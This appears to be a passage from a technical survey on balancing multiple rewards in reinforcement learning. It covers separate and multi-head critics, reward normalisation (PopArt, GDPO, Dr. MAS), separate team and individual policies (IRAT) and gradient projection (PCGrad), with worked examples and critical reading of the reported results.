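An algorithm can keep the rewards apart without building a whole network for each. Alon and Zhou tested a "hybrid" version of MCPO in which a single critic has shared hidden layers and one output per drone, much like HRA's heads. It learns by comparing its list of predictions with the list of returns. The rest of the procedure is the same, including the repeated advantages and the clipping. (Their formula for the multi-head advantage has the current and next values the wrong way round, which is probably a misprint.)

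This design needs considerably fewer weights. Each of MCPO's n critics takes the states of all n drones as input, so the total number of weights in their first layers grows with n². A multi-head critic has only one first layer, and its number of weights grows in proportion to n if its width stays the same. Shared layers can also help when the drones have similar tasks, because what the critic learns about obstacles near one drone may help it predict another's return.

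But the heads can also interfere with each other. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* adds a head for each reward to soft actor-critic (SAC), a common method for continuous actions. A simple version performed significantly worse than ordinary SAC across eight simulated control tasks, even though its heads' predictions should add up to what ordinary SAC predicts.

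Splitting the prediction into heads does not automatically improve results, and the researchers had to make two changes. SAC uses two critics and takes the lower estimate to avoid overestimation. The simple decomposed version did this for each reward separately, which made the total too low, so the researchers instead took all the predictions from the critic with the lower total. They also changed how the heads' errors update the shared layers, using a method that favours the head that is improving least. With both changes, the decomposed version slightly outperformed SAC on average.

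Alon and Zhou found that separate critics generally did better than the multi-head version, and that both did better than using a single total reward. They acknowledge that the networks have different numbers of neurons, which makes the comparison between separate critics and heads less direct. They think the main practical benefit of separate critics is that the system can create or delete them as drones join or leave.

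If a drone fails mid-episode, MCPO can stop training that drone's critic without changing the others. A multi-head critic of fixed size still has an output for the missing drone. If training continues to adjust that output, it also changes the shared layers and may make predictions less accurate for the drones still flying. The predictions for the missing drone may be out of date by the time it returns.

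Separate critics do have an advantage, but it is smaller than it first appears, because a programmer could avoid much of this damage by leaving the missing drone out of the critic's error. The output for that drone would then not affect the shared layers, although those layers would still change as the other outputs learned.

Adding a new drone is also harder than adding a critic. MCPO's actor has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, and every critic takes the whole fleet's state as input, so an eleventh drone would require changes to the actor and every critic. Alon and Zhou suggest other ways of feeding in the states, or software that allows a network's structure to change. They report their results by the number of drones, which doesn't isolate the effect of drones joining or leaving.

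Multi-head critics are still in use. In *Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Railway Network Management* (2026), a central critic outputs one value for each agent, and the algorithm calculates each agent's advantage separately. This lets the algorithm reinforce agents that performed well even when the overall result was poor.

*Mode 0* (2026), which concerns safety messages between vehicles, compares critics more carefully. One critic predicted a single value for the team. A second predicted a value for each vehicle from that vehicle's observation alone, and a third did so from both the observation and the global state. In the two variants of the system where vehicles shared an actor, the critic with both inputs was the strongest baseline. In another variant, the choice of critic did not affect the results.

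Separate predictions also help designers find out which reward is dominating, even if they don't improve learning. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* introduces a measure called influence, which is how much the direction of the policy update changes when one reward's predictions are removed from the total.

The researchers applied this to a simulated two-legged robot walking over obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the robot often stood still. They reduced the penalty's weight to 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1, after which the robot made faster progress. A single critic could also have learned from the changed weights, but the researchers could not have used it to see which weight to change.

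### A team critic and individual critics

MCPO has one reward per drone and no separate team reward. Sheikh and Bölöni addressed the case in which each agent receives both an individual reward and a team reward. Their method, Decomposed MADDPG (DE-MADDPG), gives each agent its own actor and trains it with two critics. All agents share the team critic, which predicts the team reward from everyone's observations and actions. Each agent also has a local critic, which predicts its individual reward from its own observation and action.

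The actor's parameters θᵢ change according to the sum of two gradients:

∇J(θᵢ) = E[∇πᵢ(oᵢ) ∇Q_team(s, a₁, …, a_N)] + E[∇πᵢ(oᵢ) ∇Qᵢ(oᵢ, aᵢ)]

In each term, the gradient of Q gives the change in agent i's action that would raise that critic's estimate, and ∇πᵢ converts this into a change in the actor's parameters. If the team critic's gradient moves the action 0.3 to the left and the local critic's moves it 0.1 to the right, the actor shifts 0.2 to the left.

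This arrangement handles helpful behaviour differently from MCPO. An agent's update includes the team reward but not its teammates' individual rewards, so the agent can learn to help if the team reward reflects that help. Its own reward stays separate and gives it a clear signal about its own task.

Sheikh and Bölöni tested the method on their bodyguard task, in which four guards protect a person among ten bystanders. The team reward is 0 when no bystander poses a threat and falls towards −1 as the threat grows. Each guard's individual reward is 0 when it is at a suitable distance from the person and −1 otherwise. Each guard observes the person, the other guards and the five nearest bystanders. They trained each method with eight random seeds for 20,000 episodes, or 10,000 in the simplest scenario, then measured average returns over 1,000 episodes. The MADDPG guards learned from a weighted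 sum of the two rewards.

They also tested DE-MADDPG with two general improvements. Twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) trains two team critics and uses the lower estimate when setting targets, because a single critic tends to overestimate returns. It also updates the actor less often. Prioritised replay trains more often on recorded steps where the critic's prediction was badly wrong. The team returns were as follows (closer to zero is better).

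| Scenario | MADDPG | DE-MADDPG | DE-MADDPG with TD3 and prioritised replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping mall | −7.59 | −6.27 | −4.87 |
| Random landmarks | −7.67 | −6.34 | −4.43 |
| Street | −3.43 | −2.66 | −2.13 |
| Single attacker | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

In the shopping mall, the full system improved the team return by 2.72. Plain decomposition accounts for 1.32 of this, just under half, and TD3 and prioritised replay account for the other 1.40. Decomposition's share was about 41% with random landmarks and 59% on the street. In the mall, TD3 alone added 0.66 and prioritised replay alone only 0.10, so most of the 1.40 came from TD3 or from using the two together.

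Sheikh and Bölöni argue that decomposition also deserves some credit for these techniques, because the agents share one team critic, which a programmer can treat like a single agent's critic and improve with single-agent methods. They write that this was not previously feasible with several agents, but they also cite MATD3, which had recently added TD3 to MADDPG. Since their MADDPG baseline had neither TD3 nor prioritised replay, the fair comparison is between its score of −7.59 and the −6.27 achieved by separate critics without those additions. Separate critics alone therefore reduce the penalty by 17%, compared with 36% for the full system.

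The evidence from the individual rewards is stronger. In the mall, plain decomposition alone raised the return from −1.44 to −0.30, and the added techniques lowered it slightly, to −0.41. The pattern was the same on the street, where the return rose from about −1.2 to about −0.2, and with random landmarks, where it rose from about −1.5 to about −0.2. Plain decomposition did worse than MADDPG only in the scenario with a single attacker, at −0.31 against −0.20.

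DE-MADDPG adds the two gradients without the weight that MADDPG's combined reward uses. Sheikh and Bölöni consider this an advantage, but it also means the two methods may balance the rewards differently. However, a change of balance alone would normally improve one return at the expense of the other, and both returns improved in three of the four scenarios.

DE-MADDPG separates the rewards, but it also gives one of its critics a smaller input. MADDPG's critics predict a guard's combined return from the observations and actions of the whole team. DE-MADDPG's local critic predicts whether one guard will keep its distance, using only that guard's observation and action. The smaller input probably makes this easy task even easier. The experiment shows that DE-MADDPG works better than MADDPG, but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the rewards and how much from simplifying the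 input.

Sheikh and Bölöni repeated the comparison with a single joint policy trained on all four scenarios in parallel, replacing the critics in both methods with ones designed for several tasks. In the mall, plain decomposition improved the team return from −6.97 to −5.98, and the full system reached −3.85. With random landmarks, plain decomposition did best, at −3.54, compared with −5.02 without decomposition and −3.91 for the full system. Separate critics therefore still helped with a different base method, but the added techniques helped less consistently.

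DE-MADDPG also needs fewer critic parameters than MADDPG. In MADDPG, each of n agents has a critic whose input contains all n agents' observations and actions, so the number of parameters grows with n². DE-MADDPG has only one critic with that large input, plus n local critics that each take one agent's observation and action, so the number grows linearly. Suppose each agent's observation and action together contain 30 numbers and each critic's first layer has 64 units. For ten agents, the first layers contain 192,000 weights in MADDPG and 38,400 in DE-MADDPG. For twenty agents, the figures are 768,000 and 76,800. By Sheikh and Bölöni's count, DE-MADDPG could train 25 agents with as many critic parameters as MADDPG needed for 10.

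This calculation assumes that each agent's observation stays the same size as the team grows. In the bodyguard task the observation grows too, because every guard observes all the other guards. Both methods therefore grow faster than the formulas give, although DE-MADDPG keeps its advantage. The assumption would hold in a system where agents observe only a fixed number of neighbours.

### Later versions with several levels

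Recent work still combines a team critic with individual critics. For safety costs, *SafeDiSTL* (2026) uses a central network to predict the team's average future cost and a shared local network to predict each agent's own cost. The design doesn't guarantee that these predictions agree, so training adds a penalty when the average of the local predictions differs from the central one.

*Hierarchical Lead Critic based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eckel and Meeß, 2026) extends the idea to critics that evaluate groups of any size. The method updates an agent's actor first with its local critic, then with critics that cover more agents. It samples a new action after each update so that the next critic evaluates the updated policy.

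They tested the method on drones that escort a moving target in formation. It outperformed both a system with only a central critic and one with only local critics. A version that averaged the critics' gradients, which is close to what DE-MADDPG does, learned more slowly and less steadily than the one that applied them in turn, but it still outperformed both single-level systems. The averaged version had a more elaborate actor than those systems, which may explain part of its lead. However, the method with sequential updates also outperformed them when it used the same simple kind of actor.

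A team's total reward can hide a large penalty to one drone, as one version of the escort task shows. Eight drones fly together, and the episode ends if any of them crashes. Eckel and Meeß reduced the penalty for the drone that crashes from 500 to 320. If one drone crashes immediately, the other seven have lost almost nothing, so the team's total is about −320, or −40 per drone. That looks good early in training, when drones that stay in the air collect small penalties for up to 200 steps. The system with only a central critic quickly learned to end the episode by crashing. The system that also had local critics kept flying because the local critic of the drone that crashed learned from the full penalty of 320.

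## The case for rescaling each reward

When a drone fleet can earn both of its rewards at once, their sizes affect how it learns but not which behaviour is best. Supporters of rescaling conclude that reward dominance results largely from the choice of units. They propose putting each reward, or each agent, on its own scale before combining them, which doesn't require separate critics.

In the earlier example, the fleet earns 10 for reaching the target and 1 for holding formation, and all four combinations of success and failure are equally likely. The target reward has a mean and standard deviation of 5, and the formation reward has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting each reward's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives +1 for success and −1 for failure for both rewards.

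| Outcome | Target, normalised | Formation, normalised | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses target, breaks formation | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Misses target, holds formation | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Reaches target, breaks formation | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Reaches target, holds formation | +1 | +1 | +2 |

When the fleet reaches the target out of formation, the two parts now cancel, so the update no longer reinforces the actions that broke formation. Averaged over many flights, holding formation raises the advantage as much as reaching the target does. If the two rewards are independent, the effect of holding formation reaches twice its standard error after about 4 episodes instead of about 400.

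### PopArt and value normalisation

The idea began as a way to help critics. Programs that learned Atari games in the mid-2010s usually clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man counted no more than eating a pellet. In 2016 van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues introduced PopArt, which made clipping unnecessary. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns, and the network predicts a normalised return n(s). The actual prediction is

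V(s) = σn(s) + μ

Updating μ and σ would normally change every prediction, so PopArt adjusts the network's last layer to compensate. Suppose μ and σ are both 5 and the network outputs 1, which means a return of 10. If σ rises to 10, the same output would mean 15, so PopArt changes the last layer to output 0.5, which keeps the prediction at 10.

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues extended this in 2018 to a single network that learned 57 Atari games. Each game had its own μ and σ, and the actor's updates used the normalised values, so games with large scores could not dominate training. The network exceeded median human performance.

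Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) uses a more limited form of rescaling. In 2021, Yu, Velu and colleagues recommended training its critic on normalised returns, which they called value normalisation. This makes the critic's task easier, but it doesn't change the balance between rewards, because MAPPO converts the critic's predictions back to their original units before calculating advantages. If the environment has already added the target and formation rewards together, their ratio in the advantage is still ten to one.

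### Normalising each reward

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, present a method that does change the balance. They built GDPO for training a single language model without a critic, so their experiments involve neither several agents nor a critic's errors. It modifies GRPO, which normalises the sum of the rewards. (Ichihara and colleagues had proposed a similar change in MO-GRPO the year before.)

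For each reward k, GDPO first calculates

Aₖ = (rₖ − mean(rₖ)) / std(rₖ)

where the mean and standard deviation come from the group. It then adds the results, with optional weights:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

Finally, it normalises these sums over the whole batch, which contains the groups for many prompts:

Â = (A − mean(A)) / (std(A) + ε)

The small number ε prevents division by zero. The last step keeps the updates from growing as designers add rewards. Without it, training occasionally failed to converge.

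Liu and colleagues object to GRPO mainly because it can give very different results the same advantage. Suppose a model gives two answers, each of which can earn two rewards of 1. If the first answer earns nothing and the second earns one reward, GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second earns both rewards, the advantages are still −0.71 and +0.71, because GRPO divides the larger difference by a larger standard deviation. GDPO gives −0.71 and +0.71 in the first case but −1.41 and +1.41 in the second.

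*BalCapRL* (2026), which concerns image captions, includes a more general proof. If an algorithm adds the rewards before normalising, any two combinations of rewards with the same weighted sum receive the same advantage. Normalising each reward separately generally gives them different advantages.

But separate normalisation can also lose information. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, where the first two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. All three totals are 1, so GRPO's advantages are zero. GDPO's advantages are also zero by the paper's own formula, although Liu and colleagues write that they are not. The first reward's normalised values are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, and the second's are −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15, so they cancel unless the designer gives the rewards different weights.

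Treating equal totals alike is also sometimes right. If the designer values accuracy and brevity equally, an answer that is only accurate should score the same as one that is only short. The stronger argument for GDPO is that it removes accidental differences in scale between the rewards.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on two tasks, each with two rewards. In the first, models learned to call software tools correctly and in the right format. In the second, they learned to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). The table shows the results as percentages, including those from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

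| Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B: accuracy | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B: correct format | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B: accuracy | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B: correct format | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B: accuracy | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B: answers over the limit | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B: accuracy | 50.2 | 53.1 |
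| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B: answers over the limit | 2.1 | 0.2 |

Models trained with GDPO exceeded the length limit less often than those trained with GRPO in all 15 comparisons, which covered three models and five mathematics tests. They were more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. Neither method improved AIME accuracy over the untrained models, which scored 29.8% and 55.4% but exceeded the limit in more than 85% of their answers. On programming problems with a third reward for code that runs without errors, models trained with GDPO passed about as many tests as those trained with GRPO, with fewer errors and fewer overlong answers.

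They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The 1.5B model then learned to call tools about as accurately as under ordinary GRPO, but it never used the correct format. The correctness reward seems to have dominated because it ranged from −3 to 3, while the format reward ranged only from 0 to 1. Ordinary GRPO may have avoided this because some groups tie on correctness. In those groups only the format reward varies, and dividing by the standard deviation makes its differences count as much as correctness differences do in other groups.

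Other researchers have found similar gains. Chen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about images, and those trained with GDPO were on average 2% more accurate than those trained with GRPO. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), training an image generator on either of two rewards alone lowered the other, while GDPO raised both.

### Normalising by agent

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) rescales separately for each agent rather than for each reward. Its systems consist of several language models with different roles. In one, a verifier decides whether there is enough evidence to answer a question, a search agent looks for more, and an answer agent writes the response. The agents share one reward for the final result. Ordinary GRPO normalises this reward using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rewards from all attempts at the question.

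This baseline can be a poor fit for an agent that acts more often in some attempts than in others. Suppose four of five attempts succeed and earn 1, and the fifth earns 0. Then μ is 0.8 and σ is 0.4, so the advantage is +0.5 for a success and −2 for the failure. If the search agent acted three times in the failed attempt and once in a successful one, its four advantages are −2, −2, −2 and +0.5. The mean of their squares is about 3.1, compared with 1 across the five attempts.

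Feng and colleagues show that the expected squared size of agent k's gradient is proportional to

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

plus a correction that they expect to be small. Here μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward over the steps where agent k acted. For the search agent they are 0.25 and 0.43, which again gives 3.1. Dr. MAS uses μₖ and σₖ in place of μ and σ:

Aₖ = (R − μₖ) / σₖ

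The search agent's advantages become −0.58 three times and +1.73 once, and their average square is 1.

Their proposition is that an agent's squared gradient grows at least in proportion to this mismatch, and without limit if the mismatch does. But the mismatch can't grow without limit when the number of attempts is fixed. With five attempts, every advantage is between -2 and 2, so the mismatch can make the squared gradient at most four times as large. Larger spikes must have another cause, such as changes in the gradients of the log-probabilities.

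In practice, Dr. MAS made the gradients much smoother and improved accuracy. Its average gains over GRPO were 3.2 percentage points in mathematics and 5.3 in search. The headline gains of 5.6% and 15.2% are larger because they are relative to GRPO's scores.

Most of the gain in search comes from one setting, in which each agent had its own 7-billion-parameter model. Agents trained with GRPO learned to stop searching and averaged 28.0%, while those trained with Dr. MAS averaged 43.8%. In the other three search settings, the gains were between 1.1 and 2.4 points. The researchers tested each of the method's two parts in the setting where GRPO had failed. Using each agent's own mean raised accuracy from 28.0% to 39.1%, and using its own standard deviation raised it to 42.9%.

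Dr. MAS uses only one reward, so it can't correct an imbalance between rewards, which is the problem GDPO addresses. If each agent has its own model, dividing by σₖ works much like giving each agent its own step size. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't resolve credit assignment. The search agent still gets a positive advantage when the others succeed in spite of it.

### Separate critics with normalised advantages

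A designer can also combine rescaling with separate critics, as in *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking*. In that paper, a robot must walk while its arm moves a gripper along a path at a set speed. One critic predicts the rewards for walking, another those for moving the arm, and a third those for foot placement. The algorithm normalises each critic's advantages, adds them, and uses the sum to train a single actor with PPO.

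The researchers multiplied either all the walking rewards or all the arm rewards by 5 or 10. With a single critic, the robot learned only the task with the larger rewards, but the scaling made little difference with three critics and normalised advantages.

Normalisation alone can explain the second result. Multiplying a reward by 10 multiplies both its advantages and their standard deviation by 10, so dividing the first by the second cancels the change. Without normalisation, the estimates of accurate separate critics would add up to the estimate of a single critic. The experiment is good evidence for the combined system, but it doesn't show how much the separate critics contribute.

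The system also still needs some manual tuning. The walking group alone contains weights from 0.00001 for joint torque to −400 for a failure that ends the episode. Normalising the group's combined advantage doesn't change the ratios between these weights, so one reward can still dominate the others in its group.

### Noise from nearly constant rewards

Normalisation enlarges small differences whether or not they are meaningful. Suppose four flights all hold formation equally well, but sensor errors give them scores of 0.500, 0.501, 0.499 and 0.500. After normalisation, these become 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0. The update then reinforces the second flight as strongly as if it had been much better than the third. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in GRPO's gradient has a lower bound that rises as the variance of the reward falls. Halving the standard deviation quadruples this bound.

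Wang (2026) shows how much damage this can do in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. Wang trained language models on household tasks in a text game, with a reward of 10 for success and a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the prediction reward was the main difference between them. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancelled the weight meant to keep this reward small. With weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the models ended up completing at most 1% of the tasks. When Wang removed the division, the models did as well as those trained without the prediction reward.

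So the same division seems to have helped Liu and colleagues' model learn the correct format, but it ruined Wang's models. Enlarging a small reward helps if that reward represents something the designer wants and the policy hasn't learned yet.

GDPO partly protects against Wang's problem because it applies its weights after normalising within each group. If every attempt in a group fails, a prediction reward with a weight of 0.01 contributes only a hundredth of its normalised value. The final normalisation would enlarge that contribution again only if the main reward hardly varied across the whole batch.

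Chen and colleagues handle nearly constant rewards by adding ε to the standard deviation, but ε is usually tiny. In the formation example, the standard deviation is about 0.0007, so an ε of 0.000001, the default in Wang's software, would change the result by only about 0.1%. *SLIC* (2026), a system for designing electronic circuits, gives a reward zero advantage if it doesn't vary within the group, but this doesn't help with small random differences either. A larger ε would help, but to choose it the designer would have to know how noisy each reward is.

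Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, raise a related problem with tied rewards. If seven attempts earn 0 and one earns 1, the seven get negative advantages even though nothing went wrong in them. They replace each reward with its rank in the group, scaled to between −1 and 1, and give tied attempts the average of their ranks.

Ranking limits the influence of a single extreme result, but it doesn't remove the negative advantages. Ordinary normalisation gives the seven attempts −0.38 and the eighth +2.65, while ranking gives them −0.14 and +1. In both cases the eighth advantage is seven times the size of each of the others, because the average must be zero. In their experiment, ranking raised the quality score of a model that talks to simulated dementia patients from 0.74 to 0.77. It wouldn't help with the sensor errors above, because it treats a difference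 of 0.001 like any other.

### Scale and importance

Giving rewards the same scale also erases any priority the designer expressed through their size. Suppose the route leads through a narrow gap, so that each flight either reaches the target or holds formation, but not both. The two normalised rewards are then opposites and cancel in every flight. The advantage is always zero and the fleet learns nothing, although the designer valued the target ten times as much as the formation.

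The usual reply is that designers should state priorities as weights on the normalised rewards. With weights of 10 and 1, the fleet in this example would learn to reach the target. The weights would also keep their meaning if a reward's units changed.

Weights are less reliable when one reward is much easier to earn than another. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, models trained with GRPO and GDPO quickly learned to keep answers short, and their accuracy fell at first. Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often answers exceeded the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the length constraint.

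Making the easy reward depend on the hard one worked better. When a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct, the accuracy of GDPO's 7B model on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With the same change, GRPO reached only 53.3% accuracy and exceeded the limit in 29.2% of its answers. Kim and colleagues use a similar condition for their music programs, replacing both the accuracy and readability rewards with a fixed penalty when a program doesn't run.

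Separate normalisation doesn't always help. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training language models on one or a few GPUs, lists GDPO as an idea that failed. It recommends making the reward depend on correctness when a model exploits a combination of several rewards. For drones, however, this condition would make coordination rewards rarer. If the fleet held formation in half of all flights and, independently, reached the target in half, a formation reward that required reaching the target would be earned in only a quarter of them.

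### Safety as one reward among several

Adding normalised rewards lets good results compensate for dangerous ones. Suppose the fleet also has a reward for avoiding collisions, and half of its early flights end in a collision. A flight that reaches the target in formation but ends in a collision scores +1, +1 and −1. The total is positive, so the update reinforces the flight.

Song and colleagues handle safety separately instead of including it in the sum. If a conversation with a simulated patient contains a serious safety violation, such as approving something dangerous, the algorithm discards the conversation's other advantages and gives every turn the same negative value, so good care elsewhere can't make up for the violation.

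In the experiment, GRPO produced violations in 11.5% of conversations and GDPO in 7.6%. Adding only the safety rule to GDPO reduced violations to 2.8% but also lowered the quality of care from 0.74 to 0.72. The full system, which also used ranking and rewards for each turn, had violations in 2.1% of conversations and a quality score of 0.82. Removing the safety rule from the full system raised violations to 6.8% and left quality at 0.82, so the rule did not measurably lower quality there. The rule still works only through training, so a fleet that must never collide needs a separate safeguard in flight.

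### Learning speed

Rescaling does nothing when the rewards already have the same scale, so it can't remove the noise that each drone receives from the others' rewards. Equal scale also doesn't make a policy learn every task at the same speed, as Schaul and colleagues showed by analysing a small problem.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, where a language model learned five tasks, including web shopping and database queries. They started from AgentRL, a training system that gives each task's advantages a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Even so, the model soon became almost deterministic on some tasks while still trying many alternatives on others. The tasks also interfered with each other. Late in training, behaviour that had already settled on one task could suddenly become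 more random again.

Their method adjusts how far each update can change the policy. PPO and GRPO normally use the same clipping range for every task, here 0.2. The new method can reduce the range to 0.12 for tasks where the model has become unusually predictable and raise it to 0.28 for tasks where it is still exploring. It also reduces the range whenever behaviour on a task becomes more random. The average success rate rose from 51.6% to 54.3%, although performance on knowledge-graph questions fell slightly.

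The gain depended on using both rules. The average was 48.8% without the adjustment for predictability and 47.1% without the tightening rule, both lower than AgentRL's 51.6%. The method keeps all five tasks in one network, so an update for one task can still undo what the model has learned about another.

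## The case for separate policies or corrected gradients

With separate critics or rescaled rewards, a single policy still has to learn from every reward. Some researchers see this as the real problem. Suppose the target reward would raise one of the actor's parameters by 1 and the formation reward would lower it by 1. The two changes cancel, so the parameter stays the same. More accurate critics would not help, because the rewards call for opposite changes. These researchers therefore give the rewards separate policies, or alter the conflicting gradients before adding them.

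### Two policies for each agent

*Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses separate policies. It considers tasks like football, where the team reward for a goal is rare and designers add frequent individual rewards for good passes and tackles. If these rewards are simply added together, players may learn to collect passing rewards instead of scoring. If players train on the individual rewards first and switch to the team reward later, they may forget their skills while goals are still rare.

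The IRAT method gives each agent an individual policy π and a team policy π̂, each with its own critic. During training, the individual policy chooses all the actions, and the team policy learns from the recorded results. After training, the agent uses only the team policy.

The team policy therefore has to learn from actions that another policy chose. IRAT corrects for this with importance sampling, which weights each recorded action by the ratio

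ρ̂ = π̂(a|τ) / π_old(a|τ)

where τ is what the agent has observed and done so far, and π_old is the individual policy at the time of the recording. An action that the team policy would choose half as often as the individual policy did counts half as much.

This ratio goes into PPO's usual clipped objective, together with the team reward's advantage Â. When the two policies differ a lot, however, clipping removes most of the gradient. IRAT therefore adds a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. The team policy maximises

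E[min(ρ̂Â, clip(ρ̂, 1 − ζ, 1 + ζ)Â)] − β KL(π, π̂)

where ζ sets the clipping range. The weight β starts high and falls, usually to zero, so the team policy at first largely imitates the individual policy and later follows the team reward.

The individual policy has a similar penalty, α KL(π̂, π), but its weight α rises during training. This policy starts by learning from the individual reward and gradually moves towards the team policy, so it gathers more experience in situations where the team can earn its reward.

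IRAT also weakens any update to the individual policy that would move it further from the team policy. Suppose the individual policy chooses an action with probability 0.3 and the team policy chooses it with probability 0.4. A positive advantage moves 0.3 closer to 0.4, so the update keeps its full strength. A negative advantage would widen the gap, so the update has only three quarters of its usual strength.

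### Helpful, misleading and conflicting rewards

Wang and colleagues compared IRAT with six alternatives. The first used only the individual reward, and the second used only the team reward. The third added the two rewards, and the fourth switched from the individual to the team reward halfway through training. The fifth used two critics and added their advantages. The sixth used gradient projection, which removes the conflicting part of each reward's gradient.

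In a predator-prey game, five predators chased two faster prey. Each predator received a penalty for its distance from the nearest prey and a reward of 5 for touching one. The team received 20 only when more than one predator touched the same prey. Agents trained on the team reward alone learned almost nothing because they so rarely earned it. IRAT did best. Training with two critics and training with gradient projection both did better than adding the rewards together, but worse than using the individual reward alone.

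In this game, adding the team reward to a single policy's training made the policy worse at earning that reward, even with a separate critic for each reward. The researchers attribute part of this to negative individual rewards cancelling positive team rewards. When they replaced the distance penalty with a positive reward of 1/(0.05 + distance), IRAT did about as well as before, and all the other methods improved except training on the team reward alone.

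But besides having a different sign, the new reward gives agents a stronger incentive to get close. Moving from a distance of 1 to a distance of 0.1 reduced the old penalty by 0.9, whereas it raises the new reward from about 1 to 6.7. This incentive may explain more of the improvement than the change of sign, because adding a constant to the reward does not change the advantages when episodes have a fixed length.

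In a second game, four agents had to find two landmarks, and a landmark counted as found only if at least two agents reached it together. Each agent's individual reward depended on its distance from the nearest landmark the team had not yet found. The reward rose as an agent approached a landmark but dropped when the team found it, because the nearest remaining landmark was then far away. Agents trained with most of the other methods found one landmark and stopped. Those trained on the team reward alone, or switched to it halfway through training, learned nothing useful. Agents trained with IRAT earned a higher team reward, and their individual reward fell late in training as they learned to accept the penalty for finding a landmark.

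The clearest conflict came in a game where three agents had to reach a small landmark at the same time. The agents were five times the size of the landmark, so they were bound to collide there, and each collision reduced their individual reward. Two critics and gradient projection at first performed much like training on the individual reward alone, then got worse as the conflict grew. IRAT earned far more team reward than any other method.

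This result supports the view that better value estimates cannot resolve a real conflict. It is weaker evidence that the agents needed two policies, because IRAT also reduces the influence of the individual reward over time. Agents trained with two critics or gradient projection kept optimizing the individual reward until the end, while the method that switched rewards halfway dropped it abruptly. None of the alternatives used one policy and gradually reduced the individual reward's weight, which might have achieved much of the same effect.

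An experiment that removed parts of IRAT also suggests that this gradual change matters. In the predator-prey game, without the rising penalty, the individual policy drifted back towards its own reward, and the team policy learned less from the individual policy. Removing the falling penalty made little difference in this game, where the individual and team rewards mostly agreed.

IRAT also did best in Multiwalker, where two simulated two-legged robots carry a package. The team reward was frequent because it depended on how far the package moved, but the robots were hard to control. The individual reward alone worked better than the team reward alone, and the methods that combined the two in one policy struggled to beat either.

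### Five-a-side football

The largest experiment used a football simulator. The algorithm controlled four outfield players attacking one half of the pitch against a team that followed fixed rules. The team earned 1 for each goal, and players also received individual rewards and penalties for their positions, shots, passes and possession of the ball. Wang and colleagues trained each method for 50 million steps with four random seeds and measured the average number of goals in 50 games. They did not include gradient projection here.

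IRAT reached 6 goals per game within 5 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 20 million. Players trained only on individual rewards improved quickly but began to score fewer goals after about 15 million steps, having found ways to earn more individual reward without scoring. Adding the rewards together and using two critics each led to fast early progress, but both methods ended below IRAT.

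Training on the team reward alone was slow, but it matched IRAT by the end. The individual rewards therefore sped up training without raising the final score, and combining them with the team reward in a single policy lowered that score. A designer who can train for 50 million steps could leave out the individual rewards.

The experiment also provides little evidence about coordination. A completed pass earned 0.4, more than twice the reward for a good shot, yet none of the methods produced a team that relied on passing. The players learned to dribble into the penalty area and shoot, which was enough to beat an opponent set to 0.05 on the simulator's difficulty scale, which goes up to 1.

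### Gradient projection

Gradient projection keeps one policy but changes the updates. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced the method, called PCGrad, for networks that learn several tasks. If two gradients g₁ and g₂ have a negative inner product, PCGrad replaces g₁ with

g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

PCGrad removes the part of g₁ that points against g₂. It does the same to g₂, using the original g₁, and adds the results. If the gradients do not conflict, it leaves them unchanged.

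Suppose the drones' actor has only two parameters. The gradient for the target reward is t = (10, 0), and the gradient for the formation reward is f = (−1, 2). Their inner product is −10, so they conflict. Their sum is (9, 2). A small step along this sum changes each return in proportion to the sum's inner product with that return's gradient. This is 90 for the target and −5 for formation, so the fleet gets better at reaching the target and worse at holding formation.

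With projection, the two gradients become

t′ = (10, 0) − (−10/5)(−1, 2) = (8, 4)

f′ = (−1, 2) − (−10/100)(10, 0) = (0, 2)

Their sum is (8, 6), which changes the target return by 80 and the formation return by 4. Both now improve.

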